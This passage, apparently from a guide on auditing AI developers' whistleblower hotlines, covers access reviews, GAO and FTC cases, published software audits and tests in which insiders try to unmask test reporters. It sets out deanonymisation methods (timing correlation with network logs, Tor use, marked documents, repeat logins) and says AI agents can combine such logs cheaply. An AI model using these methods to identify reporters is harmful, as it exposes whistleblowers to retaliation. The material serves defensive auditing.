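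Auditors can easily miss people on leave in step 4, because they are still employees. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service was slow to revoke access for employees on administrative leave, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. At an AI developer, that group could include a manager whom the company has suspended because of a hotline report. If the company hasn't revoked the manager's access, the manager might still be able to read the report.

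People who don't handle cases may still be able to read information about them. An administrator who maintains the case system may be able to open every case. An executive's assistant may have delegate access to the executive's mailbox, and therefore to the hotline's notifications. Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, can also give people access. For example, if a program copies case statistics into a dashboard using an account that can read whole cases, anyone who knows the account's password or can edit the program can read those cases too.

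The permission list may not match what people can actually see, so the auditor also needs to test access by logging in. The auditor sets up accounts with the same permissions as an assigned investigator, an investigator on other cases, a former member of Compliance and an ordinary employee. From each account, the auditor tries to open the planted report through its direct link, searches for its distinctive phrase, and looks through exports and shared folders. The phrase should not appear in any real report, because the search could then show real cases to people who shouldn't see them.

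The search needs particular care at an AI company, where staff may use an internal assistant that answers questions from company documents. If the assistant reads files through a service account with broad access, it might summarise a hotline report for someone who doesn't have permission to open the file. To test this, the auditor can ask the assistant about the made-up checklist in the planted report.

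### What GAO found at the Defense Department

GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) is a detailed precedent from outside AI. Congress had called for a review of the Defense Department's whistleblower program, whose hotline received 12,470 complaints in fiscal year 2018. GAO examined the five offices that handle these complaints: the inspectors general of the Defense Department, Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

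To examine access, GAO read security documents, interviewed officials and compared the offices' practice with federal standards, including least privilege. It also used the department inspector general's quality reviews of three of the other offices, and the inspector general's internal report on access faults in its own office. A staff survey also covered access to whistleblower information and its protection. GAO doesn't describe any test in which its auditors logged in to see what a user could open, so it may well have missed faults that the offices hadn't noticed themselves.

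Even so, GAO found that in all five offices, between 2016 and 2018, employees could get at sensitive whistleblower information that they had no need to know. At the department inspector general's office:

- Staff could reach numerous restricted records in the document repository, some of them through an intranet search.
- 946 folders were open to employees who had formerly worked for the hotline or for the units that investigate senior officials and reprisals.
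- Hotline staff could briefly see two case records belonging to the unit that investigates the office's own employees.
- The hotline and the two investigation units could read most of one another's cases. An internal memo said the office had known about this since it set up the case system in 2012.

Officials told GAO that the former staff probably wouldn't have known how to find the 946 folders, because people normally reached them through links in the case system. This is only slightly reassuring, because an intranet search at the same office had turned up restricted records.

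The Air Force's application let users from other agencies' inspector general offices see case descriptions and complainants' identities. The contractor that supported the system could also view cases about its own employees. Army and Navy staff could see allegations against their colleagues. In the Marine Corps application, a search sometimes returned the results of another user's search. An auditor could not have found this fault by checking permission lists.

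The department inspector general's office attributed its faults broadly to system administration and application problems, including updates that changed permissions. In May 2018, an internal report recommended testing the document repository's permissions after every update to the case system. The office began quarterly access reviews that October but did not include that test. An update made the day after a review could therefore have exposed files until the next review, almost three months later.

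Officials also said they knew of no case in which someone without a need to know had opened the exposed records. GAO noted that the office had not provided documents showing it had thoroughly investigated improper access in every instance. The office did ask the Defense Criminal Investigative Service to find out who had opened the 946 folders.

GAO was testing confidentiality here rather than anonymity, because the case systems held complainants' names and GAO checked which colleagues could see them. Even if all five offices had passed, the department would still have known who many of its whistleblowers were. An AI developer's case system should hold no name for an anonymous report, so a reviewer would check who could see other identifiers, exact filing times and logs. The reviewer could easily find the same faults GAO found, since those came from ordinary office software and staff changes.

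By December 2024, GAO had closed all seven of its recommendations on access as implemented. GAO's web page for the audit shows that the evidence behind those closures varied a good deal:

- The Marine Corps built a new database and tested it with several users searching at once, which is close to a direct check of the old fault.
- The Army changed its code so that inspectors cannot open cases in which they are or have been a subject.
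- The Air Force separated its directorates' cases and let administrators hide a case from anyone it concerns.
- The Navy wrote least privilege into its access policy, which also requires administrators to disable accounts after 30 days without use.
- The department inspector general's office moved to a new case system in July 2021. The system automatically verifies access rights after updates.

GAO had also asked the department inspector general's office to consider temporary protections for its old case system. The office drafted two procedures, never approved them, and then replaced the system. GAO closed the recommendation anyway because the office had shown that it considered the protections. Anyone who relies on a list of closed findings could miss this without reading the explanations.

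### The record of who opened what

The auditor needs both the permission list, which shows who could have opened a report, and the access log, which shows who did. Before relying on the log, the auditor has to test whether it is complete. A tester can open a planted report, export it, and read its preview in the search results, noting the time of each action, and then check that all three appear in the log. If the log omits the preview, someone could read the beginning of every report without being logged. Some systems log changes to a file but not views, so their logs can't show who read a report.

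According to GAO, a useful log entry shows what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. The company should also protect the log from alteration and deletion, because an administrator who can read any case and edit the access log can erase the evidence of having looked. The simplest way to prevent this is to send a copy of each entry straight to a system that the administrator doesn't control.

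Most entries in the log will be routine. The auditor should ask about views by people with no part in the case, exports that nobody requested, and repeated visits by a senior person. There may be innocent explanations, but they should come from someone other than the person whose activity was logged.

If the company kept no access log, nobody can tell whether anyone looked at the identifiers. The auditor can then report only that nobody knows of any improper access, not that there was none. For example, the GAO report gives eight substantiated breaches of confidentiality at the Defense Department inspector general's office from 2013 to 2018, out of 95,613 contacts, and six in the Army. The other three offices knew of none, but they said they couldn't track such incidents in their case systems. The two offices with recorded breaches may have been no worse at protecting confidentiality than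 the other three.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a worse case in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) against Ring, which sells home security cameras. The FTC alleges that, before September 2017, Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors full access to every customer's videos, and that one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women over about three months. Ring had no technical means of detecting this. When a colleague reported it, a supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

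Ring's employee handbook prohibited misuse of its data the whole time. The FTC says that because Ring did not monitor access before February 2019, it "has no idea how many instances" of improper access occurred. These are allegations in a lawsuit about cameras, not a reporting channel, but an AI developer that relied on a rule against looking at identifying data and kept no access log would also be unable to tell how often the rule was broken.

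More logging can put the reporter's anonymity at risk. A setting that records every login to the case system might also record the reporter's logins and network address. The auditor should check that the log covers the people who handle reports but not the people who file them.

### Emergencies, updates and backups

A permission list shows only who has access when the list is produced. An administrator could add themselves to the case system on Monday, read a report, and remove themselves on Tuesday, and a list produced for the auditor on Friday would not show that they had access. So the auditor also needs the record of permission changes for the whole period under review, and should test that record by asking for a harmless change and checking that it appears.

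Many companies keep emergency accounts, which let someone into a system quickly during a crisis. GAO warns that activating one may bypass the normal account process. In its manual, GAO tells auditors to look for written rules on when staff may use such accounts, a complete list of those authorised, and logs of use. It also suggests watching someone obtain emergency access. For a hotline, the auditor would pick several past uses of these accounts, ask what each emergency was, and check what the person opened.

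An AI developer might want an emergency procedure for identifying a reporter. If an anonymous report warned that someone was about to steal a model's weights, the company might have a decent argument for finding and talking to the person who wrote it. But if the procedure works, the company can identify reporters, even if it rarely does. It would have to stop claiming that it can't, or at least publish the exception.

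The test logins need to be repeated after each software update. The auditor can leave the company a short script that lists the accounts to use, the links to open and the results to expect, so that an administrator can run the tests without waiting for the next audit. The script also has to cover connected systems. At the Defense Department, updates to the case system caused some of the faults in the separate document repository.

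Backups need their own access review, because a person who restores one may be able to read the reports outside the case system, where the access log won't record it. A restored copy may also have old permissions. The auditor asks a backup administrator to restore the planted case to an isolated machine and try to read it. If the file is encrypted and the administrator doesn't hold the key, the attempt should fail, and the auditor then finds out who does hold it.

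To test deletion, an authorised person deletes the planted case and the test users search for it again, because the search index may still hold its text. Under GAO's manual, auditors also inspect a selection of recently wiped storage media, which for a hotline would include the laptops of investigators who have left.

The company should quickly delete network logs that could identify a reporter, but keep the log of who opened each case long enough for an auditor to read it. If it deletes both after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can examine only about one month of the handlers' behaviour and has to trust the company about the other eleven.

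### Keeping the hotline apart from the security team

Reading reports and searching company logs are both legitimate jobs, but someone who can do both could look up who visited the hotline just before a report arrived. Auditors call the remedy segregation of duties, which means the company divides tasks so that no one person can misuse them in combination.

To check whether anyone can see both reports and identifying logs, the auditor compares two lists of names. Suppose that 12 people can open cases or receive notifications, 20 can search the network, device or short-link logs, and three are on both lists. The auditor then adds anyone who could give themselves both kinds of access, such as the two administrators who control membership of all the access groups. That makes five people who could try to identify a reporter without help. The lists have to use names because job titles won't show,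 for example, that a compliance analyst kept permissions from an earlier job in security.

At OpenAI, Security can lead misconduct investigations, and the Global Security Investigations team is also listed among the places where staff may report misconduct. OpenAI's policy says the company will confirm that no conflict of interest exists before it assigns a report. An auditor should ask whether the ability to search the logs counts as a conflict when the reporter is anonymous. The policy gives Security no general role in reviewing AI safety concerns, so giving security investigators access to every safety report would be hard to reconcile with least privilege.

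Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives the reports, may have no access to any logs but still be senior enough to ask the security team to search them. The auditor should find out whether the team would need anyone else's approval to do so.

The table applies the method to the main roles in both companies' policies. The middle column gives starting assumptions about what each role needs, not a description of what either company has set up.

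| Role | Access the task probably requires | What the auditor tries to find |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as case manager | Reports about breaches of the scaling policy, and the messages with reporters | Assistants who can read the notifications; any power to order a log search |
| Anthropic's president | Reports that concern the officer | A way for the officer to open, search for or be notified of those reports |
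| Delegates at either company | One case, or all cases during a stated absence | Access that continued afterwards; use of the officer's own password |
| OpenAI's Compliance team | Reports, messages and case status | Members who can open cases about themselves or their colleagues |
| OpenAI's subject-matter experts | The technical part of one concern | A link that opens the whole file, including its filing time |
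| OpenAI's Security and Security Legal investigators | The misconduct cases assigned to them | The same person's name on the list of people who can search logs |

The review should also cover the company's hotline administrator, even if neither policy mentions one, and the vendor's staff, whose access the company may be unable to inspect itself.

Investigators sometimes need logs to check a report, such as one alleging that an engineer copied model weights to a private drive. But a search for everyone who opened the weights folder in October may also return the reporter's name, since they may have noticed the copying while working in that folder. It is safer to search only the accused engineer's account, have an analyst who hasn't read the report run the search, and give the investigator only the result.

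If the log tool keeps a history of searches, the auditor can read it to check whether anyone has tried to identify a reporter. The company would need a very good explanation for a search for the hotline's web address on the day after a report arrived. If the tool keeps no history, the company has no record of who looked through its logs, and the separation between reports and identifiers depends on staff choosing not to look.

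### "Did not look" and "could not look"

The Defense Department's inspector general objected to GAO's draft, saying there was no evidence that anyone without a need to know had opened the exposed records. GAO replied that being able to open records restricted to protect complainants was a problem in itself. GAO seems right, and the argument is stronger for a company that promises anonymity. Whether anyone looked matters to people who have already reported, but someone still deciding whether to report needs to know what the company could do when they report.

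To show that nobody looked at the identifiers, auditors need a complete access log for the period, including exports, restored backups and searches of the company's own logs. The people whose access it records must be unable to edit it. Even then, the log can't rule out access by routes it doesn't cover, such as photographing a colleague's screen.

The best evidence that nobody could see identifiers or logs is that they don't exist, which auditors can check by tracing data flows. If they do exist, the auditor needs the permission lists, the record of changes to those lists, and failed access attempts by test users in every role, including the most powerful. A single failed attempt by one administrator is weak evidence. GAO's manual distinguishes between whether a control exists and whether it worked consistently throughout the audit period, and a test login mostly shows that the control exists.

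A complete access log showing no improper access would have been good evidence that staff obeyed OpenAI's 2024 ban on seeking out anonymous reporters. It can't support the company's 2026 claim that it has no way to access the metadata, because that claim would be false if a single administrator could reach the metadata, even one who never had. Anthropic's statement that it cannot unmask reporters is also a claim about what the company is able to do, so a log can't support it either.

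Few companies could truthfully say there is "no way" to identify a reporter from any record they hold, because somebody usually has the power to change the permissions. A company with good controls might be able to show that identifying a reporter would take two employees from different departments, and that the attempt would alert a third person. This is less reassuring than "no way", but an auditor could check it.

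## Can an insider link a test report to the person who filed it?

An access review shows which records each person can open, but not whether someone could identify a reporter by combining those records. The most direct way to find out is to file test reports and have insiders try to identify who filed them.

Companies already hire security firms for penetration tests, in which testers attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. The testers usually try to break in, but identifying a reporter often doesn't require that, because the people a reporter has most reason to fear already have passwords. So in an identity test, the auditor gives the testers the access of a particular role, such as investigator, and asks them to name the reporter.

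The nearest official precedent is guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* suggests that organisations check whether a "motivated intruder" could identify people from anonymised data, and that they also consider rogue employees. The law firm Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation* describes this intruder as someone reasonably competent who has resources such as the internet and questions people who know the individual. The ICO wants organisations to protect against reasonably likely risks and lets them ignore purely theoretical ones. A company that claims to have "no way" to identify a reporter has set itself a higher standard than the ICO's.

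### How the test runs

The test needs three parties. Volunteers file planted reports, with the safeguards that any planted report needs. A search team sees each report as its assigned role would see it and tries to name the author. A referee keeps a sealed list of who filed each report, when and from which device.

1. The referee writes down exactly what the role can open, including anything it could get through a routine request.
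2. Some volunteers file reports from work devices and some from private phones. Others only open the hotline's page and leave.
3. The search team works for a fixed time, then gives a probability for each candidate and for "someone who isn't in these records".
4. The team lists the records that led it to each name.
5. The referee compares the answers with the key.

Some volunteers only open the page so that the team can't assume every visitor filed a report. The team has to list its records because a lucky guess proves little. With three candidates, a random guess will be right a third of the time.

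To protect real reporters during an identity test, the referee has someone replace every name and device number in the logs with a random code, and the team gives its answer as a code, such as "device 0417". Searching the logs for the test account alone would also protect them, but it would reveal who filed the test report. The referee also asks the vendor whether any real report arrived during the test period, and discards the period if one did. The codes make the test slightly easier for the channel to pass, since a real administrator would recognise some of the names, so an auditor should be cautious about a narrow pass.

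*Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes passive attackers, who only read, from active ones, who also change things. A search team should start with a passive round. In an active round, it might switch on extra logging or send the reporter a question designed to draw out a clue. The team should run the active round on a copy of the channel, because a setting left on by mistake could expose the next real reporter.

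### Four roles

*The investigator* gets the case file, its exports, the notification email and the message thread, but no network logs. The referee should supply a report that anyone on the staff could have written, so that a correct identification has to come from a technical trace. The channel passes if the investigator, after reading everything and exchanging messages with the reporter, has no more reason to suspect one employee than another.

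*The company's IT administrator* gets the network, device, login and document logs, but not the case file. This search is worth running twice, first without the report's arrival time and then with it. If the administrator can identify the reporter only when given the arrival time, the reporter's anonymity depends on keeping that time secret, which is difficult when the mail system has logged the notification.

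*The vendor's administrator* can see the hotline's stored data, web server logs, phone records and backups. They don't know the company's staff, so a network address from the company's office may tell them only that the reporter works there, but a home network address is more likely to identify the reporter. The channel passes if the administrator finds no identifier that they, or anyone they might give it to, could trace to a person. Since a vendor usually serves many companies, the referee has to limit the search to data from the client being tested.

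*The outsider* has no password and works from public information. They could be a journalist, a former employee or a competitor. The channel passes if the outsider can't even establish that someone filed a report.

In the last round, auditors should let the investigator and the IT administrator work together, since an executive could order them to share what they know. A company is most likely to fail this round. Even if neither person can link a test report to its filer alone, the company can identify its reporters if the two can do it together.

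### What the search team tries to join

The table lists the main ways to link a report to the person who filed it, and what counts as a pass for each. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise that browser later.

| Kind of linkage | What the team tries to join | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the report arrived, and when devices contacted the hotline | Knowing the arrival time doesn't make anyone a likelier author |
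| Network and device records | A visit to the hotline, and the user of that device | No log the role can read ties a visit to a person |
| Trackers and cookies | The browser that opened the form, and the same browser elsewhere | The form contacts no other company and leaves nothing behind that could identify the browser |
| Hidden data in attachments | A file's author, device or location, and the staff directory | None of the hidden details that the volunteer planted survive in any copy the role can open |
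| Individually marked documents | A mark in the attached copy, and the list of who received which copy | The role can't get both the marked copy and the list |
| Caller identification | The caller's number, and phone bills or the directory | No number appears in the case file, the vendor's records or any bill the role can see |
| Follow-up account | Logins to read replies, and the company's own logs | Logins leave no identifier, and repeat visits don't narrow the list |

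The case of Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, shows how well linkage can work. In 2017 a government agency examined a classified report that a news outlet had shared, and the creases suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. The agency's internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, according to the *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017). Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017) recounts that the agency then checked their desk computers and found that Winner had been in email contact with the outlet. Winner leaked to the press rather than through a reporting channel, but an AI developer could run the same search on an internal evaluation attached to a hotline report, using only the log of who had opened or printed the file.

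If a company gives each recipient a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, an insider who sees a copy attached to a report can identify its recipient from the copy alone. Hotline software can remove a file's hidden properties, but it can't reliably detect small changes to the text, such as an altered comma. One defence is to tell reporters to describe where a document is stored instead of attaching it. Another is to give the investigator a summary instead of the original.

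Tools that hide a visitor's address can make that person easier to identify on a company network. In December 2013, a Harvard student trying to get out of an exam emailed a bomb threat using Tor, a network of relays that conceals where a connection comes from. The FBI worked out which users of Harvard's Wi-Fi had connected to Tor in the hours before the email, according to Business Insider's *Harvard Student Arrested For Bomb Threat Tried And Failed To Hide Identity*. Schneier (2013), in *Tor User Identified by FBI*, writes that agents apparently went through the list one by one until the student confessed. So few people were using Tor that agents could find him without breaking it. An employee who uses Tor on the office network to reach a hotline could be identified the same way, so at least one volunteer should file a test report like this.

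If the channel offers follow-up accounts, the test should also cover how an investigator might deliberately try to identify the reporter. An investigator could send the reporter a link to an internal document that records who opens it, or suggest moving the conversation to a messaging app. The referee can have the search team draft such messages, then check whether the software blocks the link or warns the reporter.

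### The timing example

Suppose a developer has 4,000 staff and a report arrives at 15:00. The network log lists three company devices, each with one regular user, that contacted the hotline's address between 14:45 and 15:00. If the reporter used a company device and the log is complete, an insider with the log can narrow the possible reporters from 4,000 people to three.

Researchers measure what the search team has gained with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates into equal halves is worth one bit. If the team gives person *i* the probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

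H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When all N candidates are equally likely, identifying the reporter takes log₂ N bits of information. That is about 12 bits for the 4,000 candidates before the search and about 1.6 bits for the 3 who remain afterwards. Searching a single log therefore provides more than 10 of the 12 bits, and checking the three remaining candidates' calendars might provide the rest.

Two papers independently proposed entropy as a measure of anonymity in 2002. In one of them, *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, Serjantov and Danezis (2002) objected to the usual practice of counting the people in the anonymity set, which is everyone who could have sent a given message. They described a relay that holds some messages back at random, so any message leaving it could in principle have come from anyone who had ever used it. The anonymity set grows without limit, but recent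 users are the likely senders. They defined a set's effective size as its entropy, which can be read as the amount of information an attacker still needs to identify the sender.

The same thing can happen with three devices. If one stayed connected to the hotline for 11 minutes and the others for a few seconds, the team might put the probabilities at 90%, 5% and 5%. There are still three candidates, but the entropy is only 0.6 bits.

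Díaz and colleagues divided the entropy by its maximum for the number of users to get a "degree of anonymity" between 0 and 1. They suggested roughly 0.8 as an adequate minimum, but warned that the right figure depends on the system. That would be a poor minimum for a hotline. With two candidates, a degree of 0.8 means the attacker is about 75% sure of one of them. The degree also depends on which group the calculation starts from. Three equally likely candidates give a degree of 1 if it starts from those three, and 0.13 if it starts from the whole staff. An auditor should report the entropy in bits and the probability assigned to the most suspected person, because that person may lose their job.

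The table applies both measures to some variations on the example. Apart from the 4,000 staff and the three devices, the figures are assumptions.

| What the team knows | Entropy | Most suspected person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the staff list | 12.0 bits | 0.025% |
| Three devices visited in the 15 minutes before arrival | 1.6 bits | 33% |
| The same, but one visit was much longer | 0.6 bits | 90% |
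| Three devices visited, but there is an even chance that the reporter used a device outside the logs | 7.8 bits | 17% |
| The report could have come at any time that day, when 40 devices visited | 5.3 bits | 2.5% |

If the reporter used a private phone on a mobile connection, none of the three devices is theirs. A team that ignores this possibility will calculate 1.6 bits of uncertainty and suspect three people who did not file the report. Entropy measures only how sure the team is, so checking whether the team is right requires the referee's key.

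The fourth row implies that a reporter who used a work laptop is safer if it is common knowledge that many people report from private phones, because a search team then has to doubt its logs. But each of the three visitors is still under far more suspicion than their colleagues. The average uncertainty of 7.8 bits is equivalent to that of a group of more than 200 equally likely people, which understates the risk to a visitor with a 17% chance of being named.

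Delaying delivery has a similar effect, provided that the true filing time is missing from everything the role can see. A fixed delay is useless, because anyone who knows that reports always arrive 24 hours late can subtract 24 hours. A random delay, or one daily delivery, forces the team to consider every visitor in a longer period. How much this helps depends on how many people visit. If only one device contacted the hotline all day, a day's delay achieves nothing. (The cost to an urgent safety warning is the same either way.)

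Logging in again can make the reporter much easier to identify. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 devices visit the hotline on the day of the report, and 40 visit on the day the reporter answers a question, with the reporter's device in both groups. If the other visits are random, the chance that only the reporter's device appears in both groups is about 68%. A test would miss this risk if the volunteer never logged in again.

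A company could also hide real visits among false ones. The University of Cambridge describes a system its researchers built with the *Guardian*. The newspaper's app regularly sends decoy messages so that a genuine message to a journalist doesn't stand out. An AI developer could similarly have every work laptop contact the hotline automatically throughout the day. The log would then list all 4,000 devices, and the entropy would return to 12 bits, as long as nobody could tell a real session from a decoy by its length or size.

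A search team that measures its uncertainty as entropy, in bits, may see the figure rise as it learns more. Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) point out this possibility in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* If the team is 90% sure of one person and gives ten others 1% each, the entropy is 0.8 bits. If it then learns that its main suspect was on a plane without an internet connection when the report was filed, it has ten equally likely candidates and the entropy is 3.3 bits. The entropy rose because the team had been confident in the wrong suspect. The referee should therefore record the team's answers at several points during the search, because a company that acted on the earlier answer would have punished the wrong person.

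### What published audits have tested

GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, two open-source programs for receiving reports from whistleblowers, have both published security audits. GlobaLeaks' *Security audits* advises anyone commissioning a test to ask beforehand whether the results can be published, because many auditors may refuse later. The page lists seven audits from 2013 to 2024, and only one entry, from 2022, mentions the whistleblower's operational security.

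For that audit, the security firm Radically Open Security set aside six to eight days to examine the traces that GlobaLeaks leaves after use. Grönke and Bointon (2022) confirm in *Penetration Test Report* that the software left no cookies, because it kept the login credential in memory. But the browser's history stored a page title ending in "Report", which showed that the user had submitted or viewed one. When the form malfunctioned, it could email administrators details of the reporter's browser along with text the reporter had submitted. Administrators could also add their own scripts to the site, including tracking scripts. GlobaLeaks fixed all three faults. An identity test should look for faults like these, even though they would be of little use to someone trying to break into the system.

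The audit firm ISGroup reviewed GlobaLeaks again in June 2026, this time using AI models to read the source code. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) reports 29 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of them in a chapter on people who already have access. In one case, a recipient whom the software barred from opening a masked file could still get it by exporting the whole report. Auditors therefore have good reason to test every way of reaching a record.

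Another flaw involved the custodian, who decides whether a recipient may learn a reporter's name. The approval screen identified the recipient only by a display name that recipients could change, so a recipient could pose as a colleague and obtain the reporter's name. This flaw compromised confidentiality rather than anonymity, because the system already held the name.

ISGroup rated 14 of the 29 confirmed vulnerabilities as medium or high severity. GlobaLeaks (2026) described the vast majority of findings as low-severity or informational, which is true if one also counts the 42 recommendations for hardening the software.

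SecureDrop is mainly for sending documents to journalists, and sources reach it through Tor. The firm 7ASecurity spent 52 working days testing SecureDrop's code, its servers and a setup resembling a real installation (Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024, *Pentest Report*). The firm found three vulnerabilities, made 15 recommendations for hardening and asked 12 privacy questions. The access log for the website that sources use was empty, the server stored no network addresses, and the applications contained no tracking code. An internet provider could detect that someone was using Tor, but not that they were using SecureDrop.

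The auditors criticised SecureDrop's threat model, the list of attacks it is designed to resist, for assuming that journalists act in good faith. A rogue journalist could persuade a source to move to another app and identify themselves, and the source could not tell which journalist had written the message. A company investigator could do the same to someone who files a report.

These audits leave out the employer's own network. ISGroup excluded hosting, the operation of Tor, individual customers' installations and anything an administrator could do with legitimate powers. 7ASecurity considered attackers on the local network around SecureDrop's servers, but did not test the network a source might connect from. In its audit of the *Guardian*'s system, 7ASecurity (2024) tested the underlying code and servers but not the newspaper's own apps. A company that advertises "independently audited"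 software should be able to say which part was audited. For example, X41 D-Sec's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026) covered only the laptop on which journalists read submissions, not the server or the website that sources use.

Leaving out the employer's network is reasonable for a newsroom, because the newspaper knows when a document arrived, the source's employer has the network logs, and the two are unlikely to share that information. With a company hotline, one organisation has both the arrival times and the logs. SecureDrop records only the date and time of a transfer, according to 7ASecurity (2024), but that would be enough for the timing search above if an employer ran the system for its own staff. Software can't prevent this, so the auditor has to test for it at each company.

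### AI agents and the cost of joining logs

By late 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps using other software) can do most of the work of combining these records from a short instruction, if it has access to the logs. Companies sometimes argue that nobody would go to the trouble, which was a fair point when the work could take a skilled analyst days. The analyst had to learn how each system stored its data, write the searches, correct for differences between the systems' clocks and rule out coincidental matches.

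ISGroup's code review gives an idea of the price. Its roughly 12,000 model requests cost about $3,140, or about $77 for each confirmed vulnerability or denial-of-service fault, not counting human checking. Searching a few logs covering one afternoon should be a much smaller job. Stronger models have also come out since June.

Weak clues are more dangerous when an AI agent can find and combine them with little effort. Twelve independent clues that each rule out half the staff are enough to single out one person among 4,000. They could include who was in the office, who had opened a certain document and who was in a meeting at the time. Few managers would have paid an analyst to combine a dozen such records over one complaint, but an agent could do it for every report. An investigator with broad read access is also more of a threat than before, because they wouldn't need technical skills. The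 staff of an AI developer are about as well equipped to do this as anyone.

An agent can't read records that don't exist or that its account can't open, so deleting logs and restricting access work as well as before. But developers can no longer rely on the effort of searching to protect reporters. The search team should therefore have the same agents, with the same permissions, that people in its role can use at work. The referee should delete the agents' saved sessions after the test because they will contain lists of suspects.

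Agents can also produce convincing wrong answers. ISGroup's reviewers kept 27 of their 110 recorded candidates as examples of non-findings, after discarding many others. They could check each one by reading the code or reproducing the fault. A manager with an agent's list of suspects can only check it by asking the suspects. The referee should count wrong names that an agent gives confidently as well as correct ones, because a channel also fails if it leads the company to blame the wrong employee.

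### Why a clean result doesn't last

If the testers name the right person and have the records to support it, they have disproved the company's claim that it cannot identify a reporter. A failed search doesn't prove the claim, because another team might have succeeded with different access or more time. Díaz and colleagues similarly note that their measure of anonymity no longer holds if the assumptions about the attacker change.

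The software also changes, with Ongaro and Fiorillo counting 2,652 changes to GlobaLeaks' code between the 2022 audit and their own, including 183 in May 2026 alone. Some weaknesses also return in a similar form. In 2022, Grönke and Bointon found that someone with access to a user's open session could take over the account without the old password. GlobaLeaks responded by requiring a second login code for account resets if the user had enabled one. Four years later, ISGroup found that someone with access to a user's open session could change the password without entering the current one.

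A channel that passes the test could also fail later because the company changed a system other than the hotline. For example, the security team might start decrypting web traffic, extend log retention from 30 days to a year, or give an internal AI assistant access to the network logs. The auditor should record the roles, permissions, dates, software version, devices and retention settings that the test covered, and the company should repeat the affected part of the test when one of them changes.

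A company team that can't identify a reporter in March could also try again in November with a better agent and the March logs, unless someone has deleted them.

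## What does a hotline vendor's assurance report prove?

An auditor can usually log in to an AI developer's systems, but probably not to those of its hotline vendor. A vendor with many clients won't let each of them search its servers, so it sends documents instead. The most detailed is normally an assurance report, in which an independent accountant or auditor judges a stated claim against stated criteria. A clean report supports that claim, but the claim may have nothing to do with anonymity.

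### The documents a vendor offers

The best known of these reports is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). A firm of certified public accountants examines the vendor's controls, the rules, settings and procedures that should prevent or detect failures. The firm measures them against the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor chooses which of these five categories to include.

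AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two types of SOC 2 report. In a type 1 report, accountants give an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of one date. In a type 2 report, they also give an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, and they describe each test and its result. A vendor may instead offer a SOC 3 report, which is not much use to an auditor because it doesn't describe the tests.

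| Document | Who issues it | Criteria | Do the criteria cover a reporter's anonymity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 1 or type 2 | A firm of certified public accountants | AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | Only indirectly, if the vendor has made anonymity one of its commitments |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | Requirements for managing information security | No |
| Penetration-test summary | A security firm that the vendor hires | Whatever scope the two agreed | Only if the vendor asked for it |
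| Data-processing contract | The vendor and its customer | Data protection law, such as the GDPR | Not specifically; it covers personal data in general |

To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a vendor has to show that it assesses its security risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate is short, so the auditor should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor chose and its reasons for leaving others out. One control in the standard's annex is to produce and store activity logs, and a vendor that records every visitor's network address could easily satisfy it.

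ISO 37002, published in 2021, is more relevant because it covers whistleblowing systems, including anonymous reporting. But it contains guidelines, not requirements, so there is no standard pass mark for a certificate. It is also written for the organisation that runs the whistleblowing system, which here is mainly the AI developer. An auditor can take good interview questions from it, but a vendor's claim to follow it does not show that the vendor's servers store no IP addresses.

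A full penetration-test report might mention a log that staff can read with their normal permissions, but a two-page summary probably won't.

The data-processing contract can work against the reporter. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must follow the customer's documented instructions. This rule makes sense for payroll data, where the danger is that the vendor will misuse it. With a hotline, the reporter may fear the customer, and a standard contract puts the customer in charge of the data.

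SOC 2 reports also vary in quality. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes accounting firms performing more of these examinations, and urges the accountants who review other firms' work to look for the resulting risks. A Journal of Accountancy podcast covers doubts about the reports' credibility and ethical risks involving companies that sell SOC reporting tools. It also explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, though vendors sometimes present it as one. An auditor should look up the firm that signed the report and be suspicious if the tests it describes could apply to any software company.

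### Hotlines in the SOC 2 criteria

The SOC 2 criteria do mention whistleblower hotlines, which could easily mislead someone who searches the document for the word. Criteria CC2.2 and CC2.3 cover how an organisation communicates with its staff and with outsiders. Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics for the accountants to consider. One is that separate lines, such as whistleblower hotlines, "enable anonymous or confidential communication" when normal channels don't work.

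In a report on a hotline vendor, this point of focus refers to the hotline for the vendor's own staff and business partners, not the product it sells to AI developers. A line that is confidential but not anonymous would satisfy it. The accountants don't have to assess it, because the AICPA does not require them to check whether an organisation addresses each point of focus.

The word "anonymized" also appears in the privacy criteria, but as a way of disposing of personal information that an organisation no longer retains. Another point of focus is that organisations identify and authenticate people before giving them access to protected information. This is good advice for investigators who log in to read cases, but anonymous reporters need to use the channel without being identified.

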